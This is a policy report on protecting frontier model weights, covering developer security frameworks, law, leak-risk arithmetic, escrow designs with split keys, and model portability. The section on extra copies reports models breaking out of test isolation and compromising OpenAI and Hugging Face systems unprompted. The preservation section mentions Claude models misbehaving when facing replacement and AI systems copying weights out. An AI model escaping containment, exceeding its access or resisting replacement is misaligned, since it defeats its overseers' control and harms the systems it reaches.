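Neither RAND's levels nor the SL5 draft is binding, so a developer's obligations depend first on its own policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include misuse filters and security controls, for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it also plans "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour.

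SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at roughly that level for models that could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. The company says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

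Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but treat insiders differently. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. This reasoning would be weaker if customers also held copies, because their administrators would be insiders too and Anthropic would have no say in hiring them.

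In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) lists security measures instead of aiming for a RAND security level. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs and monitors that access. It limits the rate at which authorised staff can query the weights through internal interfaces, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run its models. Several of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL3, but OpenAI does not specify in the document which class of attacker they should stop, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are sufficient.

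OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, links protection to what a model can do. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Deciding to release an existing model's weights can trigger a new assessment. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

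*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework did not specify what a Critical model would require. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance, so a thief who took its weights could use it to help steal the weights of other models.

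Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic's, Google's adoption of these measures depends partly on whether other developers do the same. Outsiders can at least look up which attackers each level should stop, which is harder with OpenAI's list.

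### What the law requires

California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how they protect weights. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

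The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure. Developers may sign a more detailed code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They must encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and keep an internal register of all devices and locations where the weights are stored. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

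OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. None of these rules prohibits a developer from giving a copy of the weights to a customer or an escrow agent, since a transfer the developer has agreed to is not unauthorised. But the weights would still be unreleased, so a developer that had signed the European code would presumably have to enter the recipient's machines in its register and explain how it protects weights on computers it does not run.

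### The argument against extra copies

Security teams object to additional copies of the weights because each new holder adds to the risk of a breach that the developer cannot undo. The weights could be used to do serious harm or are worth a great deal to a rival, and any holder can be breached. A thief needs only one copy and can target the least protected one, and nobody can withdraw the file once it is public.

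The danger and value of weights differ greatly between models. RAND sees no point in securing individual copies of a model that anyone can download, and the European exemption for weaker models reflects the same reasoning. Weights also lose value as better models appear, so a copy that would be a serious loss today may matter little in three years. Supporters of open models dispute that secrecy makes most models safer.

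A 2026 incident is better evidence that any holder can suffer a breach. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, when the models broke through the controls that isolated them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Breaking into a company's systems is not the same as taking its weights, but the incident affected a leading developer and the main platform for sharing models, both of which have more security expertise than most customers who might ask for a copy.

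Neither of the two best-known leaks required hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta could decide who received the weights but could not control what recipients did with them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread through BitTorrent, as James Vincent reported in The Verge that March.

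The other leak came from an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, where people noticed that it performed almost as well as GPT-4 on some tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was his company's work, as Carl Franzen reported on 31 January. The leaked model was a compressed version of an old one. Mistral had watermarked it, which can help to trace a leak but cannot reverse it.

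Both cases support the argument, because in each the weights went to a limited group and soon became public. They are weaker evidence about how a bank or escrow agent would handle a current frontier model, because Meta had shared LLaMA widely among researchers and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". A recipient with a strict contract, few authorised staff and a reputation to lose would probably be more careful, though there are too few cases to estimate how much more.

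### Twenty holders at two per cent

A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose that 20 organisations each hold a readable copy, that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The 2% is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. Each holder then has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a leak, and the chance that all 20 do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

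1 − 0.98²⁰ = 1 − 0.668 = 0.332, or about 33%.

With five holders the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 50 it is about 64%. Keeping the copies for longer raises the chance in the same way as adding holders. If the 20 organisations keep their copies for five years, it rises to 87%. A contract that shortens the period therefore helps, provided that the holders delete the file.

Independence is a doubtful assumption because many holders would run the same software. RAND lists serious flaws in widely used AI tools, including a program for serving models and a framework on which many leading AI companies rely. One such flaw could expose every holder in the same week. Suppose that half of each holder's 2% comes from a shared flaw that strikes all of them together and half from causes of its own. The chance of at least one leak is then

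1 − 0.99 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.19, or about 19%.

The figure falls because the leaks now tend to happen together, and after the first one the others hardly matter. However the holders are connected, the chance of at least one leak is at least the chance for the most exposed holder and at most the sum of all the holders' chances. In this example the limits are 2% and 40%, so the 33% is near the top of the range.

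Some connections increase each holder's own risk. An attacker who fails at one bank may learn enough about the software to succeed at the next. The developer also needs a system to deliver weights and updates to all 20 organisations, and that system becomes another target. Each holder's risk might therefore be 3% or 4% with 20 holders, even if 2% was right for one.

Using different security products helps when an attacker must break them one after another, but it gives the attacker more chances when each product protects a separate copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on each link between sites. If each device has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. When two organisations each hold a full copy, however, a thief needs to defeat only one of them. If they use different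 products, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of a leak is almost 4%.

The calculation also assumes that every holder is equally likely to have a leak. Suppose instead that 19 of them have a 0.5% chance of a leak and one careless holder has a 10% chance. The total risk is then about 18%, and removing the careless holder cuts it to about 9%. The total risk is never lower than that of the weakest holder. A developer could therefore reduce the risk far more by refusing one unsuitable applicant than by imposing slightly stricter terms on everyone.

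Some copies of the weights carry more risk than others. An encrypted backup in a vault, with its key stored elsewhere, is much less useful to a thief than a copy that is serving requests. The number of copies is also a poor guide to risk, since a developer with millions of users already loads the same weights onto many machines. Adding another machine under the same controls and staff changes the risk less than giving a single copy to an organisation with its own administrators, suppliers and working practices.

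The risk added by an extra copy depends on how well the developer protects its own. An extra copy adds little risk from a state that could already steal the weights from the developer, but a great deal from a criminal group that can get past a customer's weaker defences and not the developer's. If a developer at SL3 gave the weights to 20 customers at SL1, most of the added risk would therefore come from attackers the developer now stops.

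## Escrow of model weights with a third party

Escrow is long established for software, and British regulators expect banks to consider it. Companies deposit source code with a neutral third party so that customers can maintain a program if its maker fails. If a developer did the same with model weights, the escrow agent would become another holder whose security the developer does not control.

### How software escrow works

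Baldia's practice note for lawyers, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, describes an agreement between a supplier who makes the deposit, a customer who may later receive it, and an agent who stores it. The agreement normally accompanies the main contract for the software. One example is the *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), a standard contract for hosted software from the British agent Escrow London.

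The supplier uploads a complete copy of the software within 20 business days of signing, and another after each new release. With the first deposit, it also lists the hardware and other software the product needs, the staff who understand it, and any passwords or encryption keys. Under Baldia's test, a deposit is complete if a reasonably technical person could use it to run, maintain and modify the software independently.

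The agent can then verify the deposit, usually for an extra fee. The simplest check in Iron Mountain's *Escrow Verification Services* confirms that the files are readable and virus-free and that the agent has the keys to any encrypted ones. In the most thorough check described in Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, engineers try to rebuild the whole system from the deposit and run it. On Codekeeper's website, Jordaan reports in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* that almost no deposits are complete or usable when the firm first verifies them. Codekeeper sells these checks, but the claim is plausible because suppliers have little reason to perfect a deposit they hope nobody will use.

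The agreement's standard release conditions are insolvency, the end of support and a serious breach of the main contract. Baldia adds the dismissal of much of the technical staff and a sale of the company. When the customer believes that one of these events has occurred, it sends the agent a formal notice, which the agent forwards to the supplier. The supplier then has a fixed period to object. Escrow London allows ten business days, while Baldia usually allows 30 days. If the supplier doesn't respond, the agent releases the deposit. Escode's *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021) explains that this rule covers suppliers that have closed down.

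Under Escrow London's terms, a supplier can stop a release just by sending a certificate stating that the release event has not occurred or that the supplier has fixed the problem. The agent has no duty to check whether this is true, and the deposit stays locked until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides.

After a release, the customer still has to turn the files into a working service. According to Escode, this includes recreating the supplier's software environment, compiling the code and installing it on suitable machines. Under Escrow London's template, the customer may use the material only to continue receiving the benefits of the original contract, and must keep the material confidential.

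### What a deposit of a frontier model would need

Escode's *What is Software Escrow* describes AI escrow as storing weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). These would help someone rebuild a model, but a bank would need much more to resume work.

| What the customer needs | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The weights are useless without the plan of the layers they belong to |
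| Tokenizer | It splits text into the numbered tokens the model learned, and a different one would produce nonsense |
| Serving software | It spreads the model over many chips and handles many requests at once |
| Safety filters and standing instructions | Filters are often separate models with weights of their own, and the customer tested the service with them switched on |
| Documentation and test results | Engineers need the right settings and a way to check that the restored model behaves as before |
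| Suitable chips | A large model needs dozens of accelerators, and the serving software may work on only one type |
| Staff | Someone has to install the model, keep it running and repair the filters when users get round them |

An escrow agent can store files and documents, but the customer has to arrange the chips and staff. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs would cost about $92,000 a month, and a bank that waits until the weights are released before looking for accelerators may find none available. Codekeeper offers a plan, from $1,799 a month, that keeps a failed supplier's hosting paid for and running for an agreed period. Hosting a frontier model would cost far more than that starting price.

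Deposits are easiest to use when they follow a common format. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, requires domain registries to deposit their full databases every week and the changes on other days. Iron Mountain's *Registry Data Escrow Service* explains that every deposit must follow precise format rules, and that the escrow agent checks each one on arrival. Another registry can load such a database into its own system. Frontier developers have no common format for their serving software, and a developer may change its filters several times without changing the weights.

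There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer depositing the weights of its main models with an escrow agent. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms it covers, but says customers cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. They can deposit their own prompts, settings and workflows, and any fine-tuned versions and data they have the right to deposit. Prices start at $599 a month. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, a consultant's summary, concludes that developers of closed models will rarely let weights leave their platforms. Escrow contracts are usually private, so a deposit could have gone unreported, but a developer that had made one would have good reason to tell its banking customers.

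### One bank and four events

Suppose a bank in London uses a closed American model to review loan applications. Unusually, the model's developer has deposited everything in the table that an escrow agent can store. The agent is in London and holds the deposit on Escrow London's terms.

The deposit is most likely to help if the developer becomes insolvent. The template makes inability to pay debts a release condition, so the bank can send its notice immediately. Release would probably be lawful, although the bank might have to defend its claim in an American court. The weights could be the creditors' most valuable asset, and State of AI warns that court-appointed trustees can auction a failed supplier's models. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep certain rights to licensed intellectual property, including rights under a supplementary agreement such as escrow. But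 a customer with hosted access may have bought a service rather than a licence, so the escrow contract should grant a licence from the start.

If nobody objects, the bank receives the files within about four weeks. It then needs engineers, and may be able to hire some of the developer's former staff. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* suggests that customers in this position share programmers. The insolvency would trigger every customer's agreement at once, so if 20 banks had such agreements, 20 readable copies would leave escrow within weeks. With the 2% annual risk per holder assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in the following year would be about 33%. The banks could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a single hosting company to receive the deposit and serve them all.

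If the developer retires the model, the standard terms probably don't entitle the bank to the weights. Ending a product counts as a default only if it materially breaches the main contract, and developers normally reserve the right to retire old models. Codekeeper recommends negotiating extra release conditions for AI, such as the withdrawal of a particular version or its replacement without enough time to adapt. Such a clause would make the release lawful, and the bank would find the weights easier to use than after an insolvency because the developer's engineers would still be there to help.

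Releasing a retired model adds little danger once open-weight models have overtaken it, though competitors might still learn something about its successors from its design. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes that developers put an exact copy of each deployed model in escrow and reveal it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. The proposal is meant to let outsiders check old safety claims against the model itself, but the same condition would suit a bank's claim to a retired model.

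In a contract dispute, the bank is unlikely to get the model in time. Codekeeper also suggests a release condition for price rises above a set threshold. If the bank invokes this condition and the developer replies that the rise was within the limit, the template gives either side 30 business days to request arbitration. Both then have ten business days to submit their arguments, and there is no deadline for the decision. Until the decision, the agent may not release anything, and the bank has to find another model. Baldia advises customers to negotiate shorter periods for critical software, and immediate access if the supplier acts in bad faith. But the waiting period also gives the developer time to stop a mistaken or dishonest claim. A developer is unlikely to accept a quick release over a price dispute, because a court can order compensation for a wrongful release but cannot retrieve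 leaked weights.

A government order like that of June 2026 could forbid an escrow agent to release the weights. Jordaan argues that a current, complete and tested deposit would withstand such a shutdown, but does not discuss whether the agent could lawfully hand over the model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order also covered in-country transfers. In American export law, these include passing an item to a new user within the same foreign country, so an agent in London could not safely assume it was free to give the weights to a bank in London. The letter imposing the order also threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times reported. Because the letter was addressed only to Anthropic, an agent might argue that the order did not apply to it, but the Commerce Department could then send the agent a letter too.

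The legal case for blocking a release of weights is stronger than the case for blocking hosted access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as releasing technology, because the user never sees the weights, but says that giving access to the weights themselves probably does. Mayer Brown notes that the department's own opinions from 2009 to 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A court could therefore restore the bank's hosted access but leave the agent unable to release the deposited weights.

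An American bank could face the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the order could extend to customers' own foreign employees, who might include the engineers installing the model. The partial exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June would have helped the bank only if the bank was on the government's list.

Even a lawful release would have come too late. The template does not list such an order as a release condition. If the contract had, a bank giving notice on the next working day, Monday 15 June, would have received the files between 30 June and 13 July, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. A backup of the bank's own prompts, settings and tests would have been more useful that month, because the bank could have used them with another model immediately.

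### Readable deposits, split keys and trusted hardware

The simplest design is a readable deposit, in which the agent holds the plain files or an encrypted copy together with its key. Ordinary escrow works this way. Escrow London asks for the keys with the deposit, and Iron Mountain checks that it has them. The agent can then run the model to verify it, and can release it without anyone else's help. But the developer accepts the risk of a leak from the first day, even if a release never happens. If the agent has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak over ten years is about 18%.

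In the second design, the agent stores an encrypted copy and several organisations share the key. Suppose that the developer, the bank, the agent, an accounting firm and a financial regulator each hold one share, and that any three shares are enough to recover the key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It makes the secret the constant term of a random polynomial. For a three-of-five scheme the polynomial is a parabola. If the key is 7 and the two random numbers are 3 and 2, the formula is

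f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The holders receive the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Whoever set up the scheme then destroys the formula and the original key. Only one parabola passes through any three of the points, so three holders can work out its value at zero, which is the key. The first three would calculate

f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two holders cannot recover the key, because every possible key has a parabola that fits their two points. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

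Splitting the key greatly reduces the risk before release. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.000078, or about 0.008%.

The thief would also need the encrypted file. Shared software or a common supplier would raise the figure, and three holders could also conspire to open the deposit even if no release condition had been met.

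The scheme still works if two of the five holders are missing. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being bankrupt, unreachable or unwilling when the time comes. The bank would then have a less than 1% chance of failing to gather the three shares it needs. If the scheme required all five, the chance of failure would be 41%, and an insolvent developer could block the release by losing its share. A government might also be able to order several holders not to cooperate. An American order could stop the release if three of the five holders were American. Three foreign holders could in principle defy it, so the US government would have reason to object from the start to a scheme that included them.

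An escrow agent without the key cannot run the model to test the deposit. The holders of the key shares could combine them on an isolated machine, test the model and then wipe the machine, though each test briefly creates a readable copy. They could also check that the deposited file's fingerprint matches that of the model in daily use, but this would not prove that the serving software works.

After a release, splitting the key no longer helps, because the bank has the decrypted weights and can copy them. The risk is again the bank's own 2% a year, or whatever rate fits its security. More elaborate cryptography does not change this. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a scheme in which the holders never assemble the key. Instead, they jointly convert the encrypted data into a form that only a chosen recipient can decrypt. A thief could then no longer steal the complete key during assembly, but the recipient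 would still get a readable copy.

The third design releases the weights only into trusted hardware. The key holders, or a key server acting for them, send the key to a machine only after attestation shows that it is running approved software. The bank can then use the model without being able to read or copy its weights, provided the hardware withstands attack. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format for distributing encrypted weights separately from their keys, but it assumes the key service is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it. That service is a large part of the problem for escrow, because someone must keep it running for years after the developer has failed and decide which software updates to approve. If they stop, the bank loses the model.

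*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar lock on model weights. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer would need a key from an oversight body to deploy the model outside an authorised environment. This would protect the public from the developer, whereas commercial escrow is meant for customers whose developer fails.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) divides the model among participants who run it together, so no one deposits a complete copy. The parts change over time so that pieces collected at different moments do not fit together. A bank that relied on this would not have to wait for a file, but it would need enough participants to stay in business and keep serving the model.

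### The precedent of encryption-key escrow

The main objection to escrow is that it concentrates valuable secrets in one place. Computer scientists made this argument in a dispute over encrypted communications. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device. A trusted third party would keep the device's keys and give them to the police when legally authorised. Experts who studied such schemes in 1997 found that systems with key escrow would be less secure, more expensive and much more complex than systems without it. The government abandoned key escrow in 2000. US and British officials later demanded access to encrypted messages again. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by many of the same experts, warned that stores of keys would attract attackers, that a dishonest employee could abuse or leak the keys, and that even an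 honest organisation might be incompetent.

Thieves have stolen secrets held by a third party, and intruders have misused access built into a system for official use. In 2011, thieves took the secret values behind the login tokens of the security company RSA, which other organisations used to protect their own systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the official wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

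The warning applies to an agent that stores readable weights for several developers. Such an agent could be a more attractive target than any one of them and would probably have a much smaller security team. It would also have little money at stake. Escrow London's template limits the agent's total liability to the annual fees. At Codekeeper's starting price of $599 a month, such a limit would be $7,188, while the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Abelson and colleagues also asked whether any single agent would be acceptable to both the American and Chinese governments. The June order raises the same difficulty for weights, even between allies.

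But the analogy fails in several ways. Key escrow would have covered millions of products and given thousands of police agencies access, and much of the danger came from that complexity. Weight escrow would involve only a few frontier developers, each making a small number of deposits. The police also wanted quick access. According to Abelson and colleagues, this made it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, which are normal precautions for very valuable secrets. A bank with a fallback model can wait several weeks, so an escrow agreement for weights can use both. Key escrow would also prevent modern messaging systems from deleting each key after use, which they do to protect past conversations. A developer has to keep the weights for as long as it serves the model, so a deposit does not make it keep anything it would otherwise delete.

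A leak of weights is worse than a theft of keys in one respect, because people can replace stolen keys and protect their future messages, while a developer whose weights have leaked can only train a new model. The objection is therefore strongest against readable deposits and contracts that promise immediate release. It is much weaker against an encrypted deposit with a split key, at least until the weights are released.

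### Developers' promises to preserve old weights

A developer can also promise to keep old weights itself, as Anthropic did in November 2025. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers its publicly released models and, from then on, those it uses heavily inside the company. The company's reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Anthropic also mentions the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

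Unlike escrow, Anthropic's promise involves no third party and gives customers no right to the weights. It lasts only for the lifetime of the company, so it offers no protection if Anthropic becomes insolvent. It is more useful to someone who wants a retired model back while Anthropic is still in business. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for every model.

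*On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve a model's weights if the model is so dangerous that it has to be shut down at once. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. In such an emergency, the developer would find it harder to destroy a copy held by an escrow agent. The contract could let the developer have the deposit deleted, but customers would then want strict limits on that right, because a developer could otherwise use it to avoid a release.

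## Moving a customised model to another supplier

Portability is a customer's ability to move its data, settings and customised model to another supplier. A customer with a portable model can leave over price, quality or a change in the law, without waiting for a release condition to be met as it would under an escrow agreement. How much it can take depends on what the old supplier will export and which of those items work without that supplier's model.

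### What a customer might take

| Item | Is it useful with another model? | Does it contain the developer's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own records and training examples | Yes | No |
| Prompts, settings and tests | Mostly, though prompts often need rewriting | No |
| Logs of requests and answers | Yes, as a record and perhaps as training examples | No |
| Adapter | No, it needs the base model it was trained on | No, but it shows the size of some layers |
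| Fully fine-tuned model | It replaces the base model and runs without it | Yes, slightly altered |
| Base model | It runs by itself | Yes |

According to State of AI, buyers most often underestimate the prompts, tests and filter settings that their staff have built up over months. Unless the contract gives the customer ownership of these, the supplier may treat them as part of its platform. Many companies also let a model find relevant documents through a search index that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Another supplier's embedding model produces different numbers, so the customer has to take the documents and rebuild the index.

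### How an adapter works

The weights of one layer form a matrix, a grid of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in it. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original matrix W alone and learns two much thinner matrices, B and A. Their product is the change that fine-tuning makes:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, the two together have

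2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights,

which is 1/128 of the full matrix, or about 0.8%. The 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated change but makes the file larger. At the same ratio, the adapter for a one-terabyte model would take up about 8 gigabytes.

An adapter contains only differences. Take a unit with inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.4, which computes −1.4. If an adapter adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.02 to the second, the unit computes

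3 × 0.3 + 5 × (−0.38) = −1.0.

An adapter provides only the changes to the base model's weights, such as adding 0.4 to one of them, so it can't be used without a base model. In another model, the weight at the same position has a different function, and the matrices may have different dimensions. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that customers must therefore retrain or discard their adapters when a supplier replaces the base model.

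A customer could still use an exported adapter to move between two companies that host the same model. Several cloud companies offer Claude, for example. But switching between them would not have helped in June 2026, when the American order stopped Fable 5 on all of them.

Researchers have tried to convert adapters for use with other models. *Cross-LoRA* compares the main directions in the two models' weight matrices and translates the adapter from one to the other, with no training data. Its tests used the open-weight families Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma. The method needs both sets of weights, so a customer could not apply it to a closed model. *GRAFT* (2026) describes an alternative called Trans-LoRA, in which the old model and its adapter generate artificial examples to train a new adapter. *GRAFT* itself uses an old adapter only as a starting point and then trains it on the new model with real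 examples. A customer who has those examples can also train a new adapter from scratch, so conversion is most valuable to someone who has lost them.

### The EU's right to switch

The EU's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), has given cloud customers a right to switch suppliers since September 2025. It binds suppliers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU. The Act calls cloud services "data processing services" and defines them as on-demand network access to shared computing resources that customers can scale with little help from the supplier.

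An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that the rules cover models that businesses use through an API and pay for by the token, because these businesses are in substance buying computing power. It argues that the rules also cover platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, but probably not ordinary consumer chatbots, because their users pay for answers.

The notice period for leaving is at most two months. The provider then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds, and must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch, but *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs. The migration costs would include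 training a replacement model.

The Act lets the customer take two categories of material:

- "Exportable data" means inputs and outputs, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property.
- "Digital assets" are items in digital form, such as applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider.

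A bank's training examples, prompts, tests and logs fit these definitions well. The provider must export the data in a common machine-readable format, but it doesn't have to recreate the service elsewhere. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) reports that the European Commission's guidance confirms this limit.

The contract must list any internal data that the provider will withhold to protect its trade secrets, and withholding it may not impede or delay the switch. Under Article 30, a provider is also not required to hand over digital assets that are its trade secrets or intellectual property, or to compromise the security of its service.

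### Whether a fine-tuned closed model is covered

A customer who wanted its adapter could argue that it helped to generate the file, which exists only because the customer supplied the examples and ordered the training. The adapter is separate from the developer's original weights and contains none of them, and the Act defines data broadly enough to include it. The customer could add that, because the trade-secret exception must not impede switching, a supplier should not use it to withhold the one item whose loss makes leaving difficult.

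The supplier could reply that an adapter is part of the system that produces the service's outputs, not an input or output itself. The customer would answer that it is the output of a training job. The supplier has a better argument about digital assets, because a customer's right to use a closed model normally ends with the contract. It could also cite the Act's recital 15, which excludes information that a company derives from data through proprietary algorithms. But that recital concerns data from connected products such as cars and appliances, and the switching rules contain no similar exclusion. Finally, an adapter reveals the dimensions of the layers it modifies, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

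If fine-tuning changed all the weights, the customer's case is much weaker, because the file is almost a copy of the developer's most valuable trade secret. The exception seems to have been written for such cases. The Act therefore probably does not entitle a customer to a readable copy of a closed frontier model. Whether it entitles the customer to the adapter is an open question.

No regulator or court seems to have published a decision on either kind of file. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that lawyers still disagree about which services the switching rules cover, and that suppliers must judge this for themselves until guidance or the courts settle it. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4* (2026) can't settle it conclusively, because it states that its answers are not authoritative. In Germany, a customer could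 take the question to the Federal Network Agency, which has been responsible for enforcing the Act there since 30 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

### The amendments proposed in Brussels

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the Data Act and several other laws. It would exempt contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the Data Act's switching duties if the provider is small or medium-sized or has largely adapted the service to one customer. The EU negotiated over the switching rules in 2026 but did not change them that year.

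The first exemption could matter for fine-tuned models, because a supplier might claim that fine-tuning had adapted its service to the customer. The existing Act relaxes some duties for custom-built services, but not for those that a provider sells widely from its catalogue. Even a custom-built service must let customers export their data. According to Simmons & Simmons, two committees of the European Parliament want to delete the new exemptions because they fear that providers would relabel standard products as custom-made to escape the rules.

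The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expected the Parliament to follow in February 2027. In December, however, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided. The package would also make it easier to refuse data requests on trade-secret grounds, but that change concerns connected products, not cloud switching.

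### Federal buyers in the United States

American federal agencies rely on their contracts, rather than a general right, to switch suppliers. In its 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid depending on one supplier. According to an article on JD Supra, the memo also recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, licensing, transparent prices, and the portability of data and models.

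"Model portability" could mean delivery of the weights, but the phrase does not oblige a supplier to deliver them. In *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*, Centre Law Group interprets the rules as calling for explicit clauses on who owns training data, model weights and anything derived from them. An agency that pays a contractor to customise an open-weight model could reasonably insist on receiving the customised model. If the model is closed, owning the customised version would not by itself give the agency a copy.

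By contrast, a second memo, from December 2025, says that agencies should not require suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). The memo explains how agencies should check that language models comply with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles, and the instruction concerns the documents they request for that purpose. It does not forbid an agency to buy a copy of the weights, but a supplier could use it as an excuse to refuse.

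### What suppliers export after fine-tuning

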